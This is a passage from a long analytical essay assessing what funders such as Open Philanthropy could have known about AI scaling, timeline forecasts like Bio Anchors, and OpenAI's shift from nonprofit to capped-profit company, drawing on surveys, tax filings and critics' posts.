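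A reader in 2020 had some warning of the mistake. Kaplan and colleagues noted that their advice on data contradicted Baidu's, and that their own formulas contradicted each other at high compute. The second conflict almost disappears if data grows as fast as Hoffmann recommends. The mistake mattered less to a funder than to a lab's engineers. It wasted compute and understated the need for text, but the main conclusion, that more compute lowers the loss predictably, still held.

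Scaling continued far beyond GPT-3. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. From 2024 the leading labs also used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to teach language models to reason at length before replying. Results improved with both more of this training and longer reasoning. By 2026 models trained this way were solving open problems in mathematics. The 2020 formulas don't cover the gains from more reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, because they describe only how well a model predicts text. Both also require compute beyond the original training run, and longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

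## Forecasts and surveys of AI progress

A forecast with a date and a number is useful evidence because nobody can adjust it once the outcome is known. Few people made such forecasts about AI between 2015 and 2021, and most of those who did predicted when AI would match human abilities. Hardly anyone made numerical forecasts of how the labs would develop. One exception was a forecast of costs by Open Philanthropy's own staff, which potential investors in Anthropic could have used.

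### The 2016 survey of researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 replied. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, respondents gave this a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061.

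The forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the 50% date was 45 years away. When they asked other respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, it was 122 years away. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every job, so the two dates should have been close together. Respondents also put the automation of their own job, AI researcher, between 80 and 124 years away, depending on where they had studied. The form of the question had a smaller effect. People who named the year by which an event would reach a given probability gave dates roughly 30% nearer than people who gave the probability for a fixed year.

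Researchers also disagreed. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to match people at every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Forecasts did not clearly differ by seniority or citation count, so a funder could not have improved on the average forecast by listening only to the most eminent researchers.

The survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, some of which can now be checked. Respondents expected AI to write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade by 2026, and ChatGPT could do that about three years earlier. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by 2022, which was too soon. Their largest errors were in mathematics. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, in about 2050, and to routinely prove publishable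 theorems in about 2059. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a similar competition for school students, in July 2025, and by 2026 they were solving open research problems.

Grace and colleagues published their survey two months after the OpenAI grant, though Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for the work and may have seen the results earlier. The median forecast moved by 77 years when the question changed, so a funder could not have planned around it. But even the respondents with the later dates gave full automation a 10% chance within 20 years, so the survey was not a good reason to ignore the possibility.

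### Karnofsky's 10%

Holden Karnofsky had reached the same figure by a different method. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a very thorough investigation would support this, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. For comparison, he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat over the same period at 5% or less.

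Karnofsky started with the 2012 and 2013 survey described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). The leading researchers surveyed gave a median date of 2024 for a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs. Karnofsky thought such answers were mostly off the cuff and gave them little weight. He relied more on long conversations with his technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were working with three other young researchers on a list of the main unsolved problems in AI. The list did not look especially long, many of the problems might have overlapping solutions, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. Taken together, the views of the people working on the list implied a probability of 10% or more.

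Nobody can score the forecast before 2036, and even then it would be hard to score because it sets only a minimum. Its omissions matter more for the 2017 grant. Karnofsky pictured progress as coming from further work on deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar importance. He mentioned that better hardware had been a key factor in the past. But when he looked for trends to extrapolate, the most relevant work he found compared computers' processing power with the brain's, and he thought that comparison had little bearing on what AI would be able to do.

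He even cited Deep Speech 2, but only for beating human transcribers, not for its measurements of how errors fell with more data. Open Philanthropy therefore had one of the best early measurements of scaling ten months before the OpenAI grant, but used the paper to support a different point, as most readers in 2016 would have done.

### Cotra's report

Four years later Open Philanthropy had a far more detailed forecast, and compute was at the centre of it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* for comment in September 2020, eight months before the Anthropic investment. It is better known as "Bio Anchors", because it uses facts about biology to guess how much compute a transformative model would need. The method has five steps:

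1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.
2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that amount. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three and a half years, down to a limit.
3. Estimate how quickly compute will get cheaper. She assumed that the price would halve every two and a half years.
4. Estimate how much somebody will pay for one training run. She assumed $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years until 2040 and then more slowly, up to 1% of the output of the largest national economy.
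5. For each year, work out the probability that the compute somebody can afford is at least as much as the model needs.

The first step is the strangest, since nobody has built such a model. Cotra used six anchors. The median estimates below are in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ of them.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Operations needed in 2020 |
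|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one human brain computes while growing up | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | A network based on the brain that learns from very short tasks | 10³¹ |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with longer tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with very long tasks | 10³⁸ |
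| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

She gave each anchor a weight and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, reserved 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

Under the medium-horizon anchor, for example, training requires 3 × 10³⁴ operations in 2020. The requirement halves every two years, falling to about 5 × 10³³ by 2025. At the price Cotra projected in a 2022 update, $1 billion would buy about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 2025. Training would therefore need 1.4 million times more compute than anyone can afford, a gap of about 20 doublings. Better algorithms close the gap by 0.5 doublings a year, cheaper compute by 0.4 and higher spending by 0.5, for a total of 1.4. At that rate the gap closes in a little under 15 years, around 2040, with a training run that costs about $160 billion. The same calculation for the short-horizon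 anchor gives 2033.

Combining all its anchors, Cotra's model gave an 8% chance that enough compute to train transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her own median for the arrival of transformative AI was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in August 2022.

### Where the report went wrong

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that most of it had held up well. Progress had come from compute, as Cotra expected, and she had been close on how quickly spending would grow and prices would fall. Her large error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when later measurements put the gain at about 200%. John Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of the model that Tom Davidson had published at Open Philanthropy in 2023 and got a date of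 2030.

Should Cotra have known better in 2020? Her main source was a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier of 2012, halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two years or more, because she thought progress would be slower on a task as broad as transformative AI. She admitted that this was the part of the model she had thought about least. The table repeats the medium-horizon calculation with different rates of algorithmic progress. (The last two rows ignore the limit that she placed on total progress.)

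| Compute needed halves every | Source of the rate | Year the model becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Cotra's assumption | about 2040 |
| 16 months | Hernandez and Brown's figure, unadjusted | about 2037 |
| 7.6 months | Later measurements | about 2031 |

If Cotra had used the best published figure without adjusting it, the date would have moved by only three years. The other six years depend on later research, which showed that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks at the frontier than on an easy one like matching AlexNet. It would be unfair to blame her for not knowing this.

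A better criticism is that the model left out too much uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the safety lab Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for quantities like algorithmic progress. Ranges would have put more probability on early dates, even without new evidence. The blogger nostalgebraist, whose doubts about GPT-3 turned out to be too strong, noticed at the time that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers.

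Other readers kept Cotra's framework but changed the inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, called the report the best thing anyone had written on timelines, but he thought a transformative model would need much less compute than Cotra did. He remembers changing each input in her spreadsheet to what he believed and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that a method that can give 2030 or 2050 equally well is only a more elaborate way of stating the user's intuition. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

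### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, ten weeks after Anthropic announced its first investment, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast written as a story that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. In the entry for 2023, companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train a single model that handles both text and images. Some entries were too cautious. For example, he expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but in November 2022 Meta announced a system that played at a strong human level.

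In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Kokotajlo says his scenario "held up pretty well". He is not a neutral judge, and people remember the scenario partly because it did well, while nobody keeps count of the ones that failed. But he worked from public sources, nearly all of which were available when Anthropic's investors committed. The scenario is good evidence that a well-informed reader in 2021 could have treated rapid, expensive progress as the main scenario, though much weaker evidence that such a reader should have done so.

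### Two tests of forecasters

In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the advisers Karnofsky had consulted in 2016, set up a more systematic test. He used money from Open Philanthropy to pay professional forecasters at the company Hypermind to predict scores on several AI benchmarks. Their median forecast for June 2022 was that the best model would solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition math problems. The best model solved 50.3%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Steinhardt's finding that results fell in the "far right tail" of what forecasters had thought possible. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023.

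Hypermind's forecasters had the largest errors. The public forecasting site Metaculus and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, meaning their probabilities most closely matched how often things happened. Progress also surprised some very good forecasters specialising in AI whom Steinhardt had consulted. He thinks the MATH result surprised nearly everyone, and that the better forecasters differed mainly in how quickly they adjusted afterwards.

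In the second, larger test, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people from June to October 2022 for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in those threats, and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions about world affairs. One question was how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by the end of 2024. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Hadshar and the institute, compares the answers with Cotra's. The median superforecaster predicted $35 million. Two years earlier, Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025.

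Estimates of the cost of the largest training run passed $35 million in 2023, more than a year before the forecast period ended. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 two months before the tournament closed, though outsiders did not learn this until the following March. Many of the superforecasters had estimated the current cost and added a modest amount. Cotra had instead asked what a company would be willing to pay if it thought the result might transform the economy.

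The two figures would have led an investor in Anthropic to very different conclusions. If the largest runs were going to cost $35 million, the $124 million that Anthropic raised in May 2021 would pay for three of them. If they were going to cost $1 billion, it would pay for an eighth of one, and the company would have to keep raising money on terms acceptable to much richer investors. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff had put a document containing the higher figure online eight months before the raise. Cotra was right that spending would rise, though she later became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion by 2025.

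The disagreement about spending also made a large difference to timelines. With the superforecasters' figures in place of Cotra's for spending, hardware prices and algorithms, her model gives a median of about 2090. The superforecasters themselves were even more sceptical. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, which was the tournament's definition of transformative AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate barely moved either side, although participants had an incentive to persuade one another.

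In September 2025 the institute scored the first 38 questions to have known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
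| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected green hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air to advance much faster than those technologies did, so the superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. How useful that rule would have been to a funder depends on the trend. Extending the growth in compute that OpenAI reported in 2018 would have led a funder to expect billion-dollar training runs by early 2021, several years too soon.

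Both tests came too late to inform the OpenAI grant and, very likely, the Anthropic investment, but they can still show how hard the problem was. People with excellent forecasting records, who could read the GPT-3 paper and the scaling laws, badly underestimated what models would do within a year or two. A funder who did the same in 2017, with much less evidence, was not unusually careless. But the tests don't show that rapid progress was unforeseeable. The experts gave rapid progress two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, and Open Philanthropy had advisers who knew more about AI than most people in either group, so judging it by the standard of a skilled generalist would be too generous.

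### The argument over Open Philanthropy's timelines

When Yudkowsky argued in December 2025 that Open Philanthropy's timelines had been foreseeably too long, some of his critics accepted his description of them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with some inside knowledge of the funder, agreed that a median of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin was a fair description of its views in about 2020. Karnofsky pointed to the probabilities he had published in November 2021, which he said had been his view for several years: at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

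The disagreement was over how much the median mattered. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, believed that most of the funder's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios in which AI came sooner or was more dangerous than Yudkowsky's summary suggested. His best evidence was the 2016 post in which Karnofsky wrote that without the 10% estimate, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but Open Philanthropy would not have given it such high priority. Shah made a similar point about technical research, arguing that people nearly always want to prepare for the early scenarios because those are easier to influence, so a shorter median would have changed few grants. Both men have worked for organisations that Open Philanthropy funded, which gave them a good view of its decisions and perhaps some sympathy for it. But Karnofsky made his statement before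 the OpenAI grant, so hindsight can't have influenced it.

Yudkowsky's case rested on his recollection that the funder's staff had told people Cotra's report was representative of the views that would decide whether MIRI got money. Cotra had warned in 2020 that her conclusions did not yet reflect an "institutional view". However, Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, writes that the team behind such reports existed to investigate and document the beliefs that drove the organisation's priorities. A report from that team very likely had some influence on how grantees thought they should present themselves.

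The published numbers may also have understated how seriously people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines. One participant in the discussion remembered a confidential event in 2018 at which two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy on AI wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important without convincing them that it was dangerous. If this recollection is accurate, it strengthens Yudkowsky's complaint about what Open Philanthropy promoted in public but weakens his complaint about what guided its grants.

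### Yudkowsky's own forecasts

Several people replied that Yudkowsky had published very few forecasts that anyone could check. One participant found two, both partly jokes. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he suggested in a tweet that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which implies about 2028. The participant thought it fair to read these as a median of 2028 to 2030, because otherwise people who joke would have an advantage over people who write 100-page reports. On that reading, Yudkowsky will have forecast better than Cotra if extremely dangerous AI arrives before about 2037, and worse if later.

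Yudkowsky answered that it is better to say "I don't know" than to say a lot of wrong things. He had told Cotra that neither of them knew, that her premises were false, and that if he had to name a direction, her timelines were too long. This is a reasonable position for a critic, who can show that a forecast is faulty without producing another, but it was less useful to a funder, which had to decide how much to spend each year and could not act on a direction alone. His long critique of the report also appeared in December 2021, after both the OpenAI grant and the Anthropic investment.

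Yudkowsky does have one forecast with a probability and a clear result. He gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Paul Christiano, the former Open Philanthropy adviser, gave 8%. AI did win gold by then. This is modest evidence, and someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one on questions of this kind. Both forecasts were much better than the superforecasters' 2.3%.

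### More right than most, and as right as the evidence allowed

Much of the dispute comes from judging Open Philanthropy by two different standards. Karnofsky mostly compared it with other people. He knew of very few who had contradicted his numbers with equally specific ones that now look more accurate, though he credited Kokotajlo with being closer in one exchange. By this standard the funder did well. In 2016 it took seriously a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, when most people did not think about the subject, and Cotra's median was about ten years earlier than that of the researchers in the 2016 survey. One participant added that Open Philanthropy's advisers had earned unusually high returns by betting that AI would progress faster than market prices implied.

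Yudkowsky was asking whether the funder had believed what the evidence supported. Being ahead of most people does not settle this, because most people may have been ignoring the evidence altogether. The answer probably differs between the two large bets.

A forecast of at least a 10% chance by 2036 was reasonable in March 2017. The survey data were flawed but supported at least that probability, and nobody had published measurements that would have justified a precise date. If Open Philanthropy missed something then, it was the connection between better AI and higher spending on computing, which a more accurate median forecast would not have shown.

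By May 2021 the evidence had improved, and the funder's forecast did not fully reflect it. GPT-3's performance had matched the scaling curve that Kaplan and colleagues had published, and Hernandez and Brown had measured faster algorithmic progress than Cotra assumed. Cotra also noted in her own footnotes that some of the advisers she most respected had shorter timelines than hers. A median in the 2040s, with clearly more than an 8% chance by 2030, would have been easier to defend than the forecast she gave, and within two years she had moved to a median of 2040 herself. A median of 2030 would have required choosing among anchors that differed by factors of millions, with almost no evidence to favor one over another. Kokotajlo made such a choice, and it now looks like a good one, but in 2021 a careful funder would have had good reason to treat his median as one serious possibility among several.

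## The public record of how OpenAI was changing

There were almost no forecasts of how the labs would develop, so a funder had to judge OpenAI's future from its announcements, its leaders' interviews, its tax filings and its critics' arguments. In March 2017 this record went back fifteen months and was mostly reassuring.

### What OpenAI said at its launch

On 11 December 2015 OpenAI introduced itself as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the press release the same day. OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. It also expected to work with companies "to research and deploy new technologies", which left some room for commerce.

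The wording on openness has since changed. In the press release, OpenAI wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website a day later. In the copy that OpenAI (2015) now hosts, the sentence ends "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Readers at the time could see that OpenAI had left itself room to hold things back for safety, but someone who reads only the current copy may think that it promised openness without conditions and then broke the promise.

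Sam Altman was less guarded in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Scott Alexander quoted at length in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone," Altman said. He added that OpenAI could focus on what was best for humanity because it was not a for-profit company "like a Google". In essays published early that year, before OpenAI existed, Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and asked for regulation. The essays were good evidence that he took the danger seriously, but they did not discuss how a safety-minded lab would fund itself.

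In October 2016, five months before Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, the New Yorker published a profile of Altman that should have made a careful reader doubt the promise of openness. It describes a conversation in which Dario Amodei pointed out that people believed OpenAI meant to build a friendly AI and release its source code. Altman replied that OpenAI did not plan to release all of its code, but he would rather not correct that impression. When Amodei asked what the goal was, Greg Brockman admitted it was a little vague.

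Evidence against a commercial turn was stronger. The Associated Press article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* describes OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption. OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that it planned no joint ventures with for-profit organisations and did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". These plans did not bind OpenAI permanently, but an organisation has more reason to be careful with the tax authorities than with a journalist. A funder who had read the application in March 2017 would reasonably have thought a for-profit turn less likely.

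### How much of the billion arrived

OpenAI announced that its funders had committed $1 billion, but that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction of this in the next few years". Levy's introduction to his interview, quoted in *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers* (pbokelly, 2015), described the money as pledges "to be paid over a long time period". A careful reader could therefore tell from the start that OpenAI did not yet have the full $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) revealed that Elon Musk had proposed the figure, and that Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million.

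ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects the nonprofit's tax filings, which record how much it received:

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | $30.8 million |
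| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million | $21.3 million |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $1.4 million | $19.9 million |

Contributions over the six years came to about $133 million, or 13% of the pledge. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was more than a fifth of the contributions. OpenAI's own totals, under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors, are consistent with the filings.

At the end of 2016 OpenAI had net assets of $2.6 million, enough for about five weeks at its 2017 rate of spending. The public could not have known this figure in March 2017, because the filing for 2016 was not due until May. Open Philanthropy could have asked for the accounts, as donors of such sums often do, and may have done so. With so little in reserve, OpenAI depended on a few people's continued goodwill, though this may not have worried its leaders, since rich donors often pay as the bills arrive.

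By May 2021, OpenAI's filings for 2016 to 2018 were public. They showed that spending had more than quadrupled in two years and had exceeded income in 2018. The filings were the best public source on OpenAI's money, but they became much less informative from 2019, just as the sums became large. Most of the staff moved that year to the new company, which did not have to publish accounts.

### Reasons to expect a commercial turn in 2017

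Someone who ignored OpenAI's own statements could still have reasoned from what tends to happen to organisations in its position.

OpenAI's rivals were far richer. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $13.9 billion on research and development in 2016, more than 1,200 times OpenAI's total expenses. Only part of this went to AI, but the gap was a good reason to expect OpenAI to want far more money if it meant to stay at the frontier, as Open Philanthropy assumed it would when making the case for the grant. The gap was a much weaker reason to expect OpenAI to form a for-profit company, because Musk could have paid the whole $1 billion, a larger firm could have bought the lab, or OpenAI could have kept to research that needed little computing.

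Competition for researchers bore more directly on OpenAI's legal form, because a donor can pay for computers but a nonprofit has no shares to offer its staff. Instead, OpenAI at first offered its founding researchers stock in Altman's start-up investment firm, Y Combinator, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. It also paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, $1.9 million in 2016, when pay made up 59% of its expenses. In 2017 it spent nearly twice as much on staff as on cloud computing. These details became public only later, but the press was already covering the competition for researchers. In April 2016 one of the founders, Wojciech Zaremba, told *Wired* that he had turned down offers worth two or three times his market value, and that such offers had put him off. A funder could have taken his story as evidence that rivals would keep bidding,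 or that enough good people would accept less for the sake of the mission.

US health insurers are the best-known precedents for a nonprofit changing its form. Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans had been nonprofits for decades when their national association began letting them become for-profit in 1994. Blue Cross of California had already set up a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993, and when it converted fully in 1996, it had to endow two charitable foundations with about $3 billion. The usual argument for converting was access to capital. OpenAI later took the same two steps, creating a for-profit arm in 2019 and converting more fully in 2025.

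In hindsight, it is easy to overrate OpenAI's resemblance to the Blue Cross insurers. The insurers had customers, revenue and for-profit competitors selling the same thing, while OpenAI in 2017 had no product. Regulators could also refuse a conversion, as Maryland's did in 2003 with the insurer CareFirst. The probability of conversion also depends heavily on the comparison group. Very few of the million or more charities in the United States ever convert, but a substantial minority of the Blue Cross plans did. A funder could have justified almost any figure between 1% and 25% by choosing the group. Even a 1% chance would have been a reason to ask OpenAI's lawyers what would happen to the board seat if the lab converted.

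Anyone in AI safety would also have known the race model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2013 as *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team in it has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will cause no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If there are two teams and each knows the other's capability, the leader chooses

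safety = lead ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. The lead is the difference in capability. Enmity is 0 if a team does not mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and there is a 70% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the other team would do better to cut its own precautions and try to win. With enmity of 0.5, the leader can afford a level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

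The model by Armstrong and his co-authors gives a reason to expect OpenAI to neglect safety under pressure, but it doesn't include money, investors or legal forms. To predict a for-profit company from it, a funder would also have had to assume that money buys capability, which was again the question about scaling. The model's implications for secrecy are also ambiguous. It finds that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, so a lab that took it seriously would have had a respectable reason to publish less.

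### What the critics predicted

In December 2015 Alexander argued that OpenAI's openness could be disastrous. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes to be sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first and therefore works faster. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers understand the danger and join the careful team. Publishing everything would remove that advantage, because Dr. Amoral could download the careful team's work and skip the tests.

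The argument holds only if AI goes from modest to superhuman abilities very quickly and is hard to control. If progress is slow, there is time to correct mistakes, and wide access to AI is a sensible protection against concentrated power. In the version on the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* page, Alexander states the fast, dangerous scenario as his own view. Hibbard (2016) replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. If so, Dr. Amoral would need a great deal of money as well as the plans. OpenAI would need a great deal of money too, though neither writer drew that conclusion.

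Alexander's main fear did not come true, since OpenAI kept its strongest models to itself. He had thought about companies dominating AI, but only as the danger that OpenAI was supposed to prevent, and he considered it tolerable compared with extinction. He never raised the possibility in the essay that OpenAI might become such a company. He came closest near the end, where he reported hearing that competition between labs was intensifying and feared that they would "throw every other value under the bus" to avoid being overtaken. This described the pressure on OpenAI very well, but it was an aside about the whole field, and he did not predict which values the labs would give up first.

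Ben Hoffman's two posts appeared in April 2017, just after the grant, so they could not have informed it, but nearly all of their reasoning was available a month earlier. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman argued that if OpenAI's research was relevant to superhuman AI, the lab was giving DeepMind a close competitor and making a race more likely. If the research was not relevant, he argued, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and attention away from the groups working on the real problem. He thought the second case more likely.

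That was the wrong choice, because OpenAI's methods turned out to be highly relevant. There is also little sign in the record of the predicted shortage of money for long-term safety work. Six months later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more than seven times its previous grant. The warning about a race looks much more accurate now, especially since ChatGPT. But commenters objected at the time that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had strong labs, and that AlphaGo had done far more than OpenAI to start a race in Asia. OpenAI probably did speed up the race later, but this doesn't show that it was already doing so in 2017.

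In the second post, Hoffman argued that $30 million was too small to matter to a billion-dollar nonprofit, so the real benefit to OpenAI must have been Open Philanthropy's endorsement. A commenter replied that a pledge of a billion dollars was not the same as a billion in the bank, and the tax filings confirmed this. Hoffman answered that if the money did matter, it was enlarging an organisation that made AI more dangerous. That preserved his objection to the grant, but not his argument that the grant's size showed OpenAI was really getting an endorsement.

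Hoffman's most useful remark was in the comments. One reader reported that everyone they had talked to who was close to OpenAI agreed it was open "in name only", and that safety-minded staff were quietly steering it. Hoffman replied that private hints from insiders mattered little compared with institutional incentives. This was the closest either critic came to warning about OpenAI's later development, and Open Philanthropy, which relied on its friends at the lab, could have benefited from it.

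It would be wrong to judge outsiders' foresight by these two writers alone, because there were many other warnings:

- May (2015), in *Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve*, compared open-source AI to publishing the designs of nuclear weapons.
- O’Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) summarised Bostrom's argument that openness about code and science could tighten a race.
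- Lawrence (2015), in *OpenAI won’t benefit humanity without data-sharing*, worried that open algorithms would not be enough.
- The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What will it take to build virtuous AI?* (2015) quotes, asked who would define a good outcome and doubted that removing the profit motive would remove the risk.

With Alexander and Hoffman, that makes six critics in sixteen months. Three of them mainly feared too much openness, which is close to the opposite of what happened. Their warnings may look mistaken partly because OpenAI listened to such arguments and published less. The critics argued at length about who would get to use OpenAI's discoveries but hardly discussed who would pay for them. Nobody predicted the for-profit turn in print, but that doesn't make it unforeseeable for a funder, who could have asked OpenAI directly.

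### The Charter

The public evidence changed in the spring of 2018. Musk had left OpenAI's board in February, and OpenAI had said it was looking for new funders. In April it published a Charter. Clark (2018), testifying to Congress for OpenAI that month, described the Charter as the document that governed how the organisation approached its mission.

Two sentences in it matter most. OpenAI wrote that it expected to need "to marshal substantial resources", and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and "stakeholders" that could compromise broad benefit. It also expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The Charter contains no promise to remain a nonprofit, and indeed doesn't use the word. A reader who compared it with the 2015 announcement would have noticed the omission, and might have wondered which stakeholders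 a charity expected to have conflicts with. (OpenAI's leaders had privately discussed a for-profit form the year before, according to notes quoted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*.)

OpenAI also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective, because advocacy alone would not be enough. A month later, OpenAI's "AI and Compute" documented growth in compute, which meant that staying at the cutting edge would cost more and more. An outsider could now reasonably expect OpenAI to seek large amounts of capital, though it was not yet clear what form that capital would take.

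The Charter did include one unusual safeguard against a race. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, so nobody outside could have enforced the promise.

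OpenAI's tax filings were a much worse guide to its intentions. Willison (2026) compared their mission statements year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. OpenAI dropped the sentence about openly sharing its "plans and capabilities" from the filing for 2018, which fits the Charter. But it kept describing itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in every filing until 2023, four years after it had taken on investors.

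### The capped-profit company

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) said that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing, talented staff and supercomputers in the coming years, and that it had decided to grow much faster than it had first planned. Vice's *OpenAI’s mission to benefit humanity now includes seeking profit* cited a *Wired* report that the aim was to compete with corporate labs such as DeepMind.

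LP stands for limited partnership. The original nonprofit was the general partner, which runs the business, and its board controlled the company. Investors and employees were limited partners, who put in money or work and had a claim on the returns. They all signed agreements putting the company's duty to the Charter ahead of their financial interests, even if that meant losing their whole stake.

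Only a minority of the board could hold stakes in the company at any one time, which meant at most three of the eight directors. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including every decision to pay out money. Three directors were employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five were not, among them Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy therefore kept its seat after the change and now had a say in governing a much larger enterprise, which is a point in favour of the 2017 terms. The rules left some gaps. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was a director while his charitable foundation was an investor, and OpenAI did not explain whether that counted as a stake.

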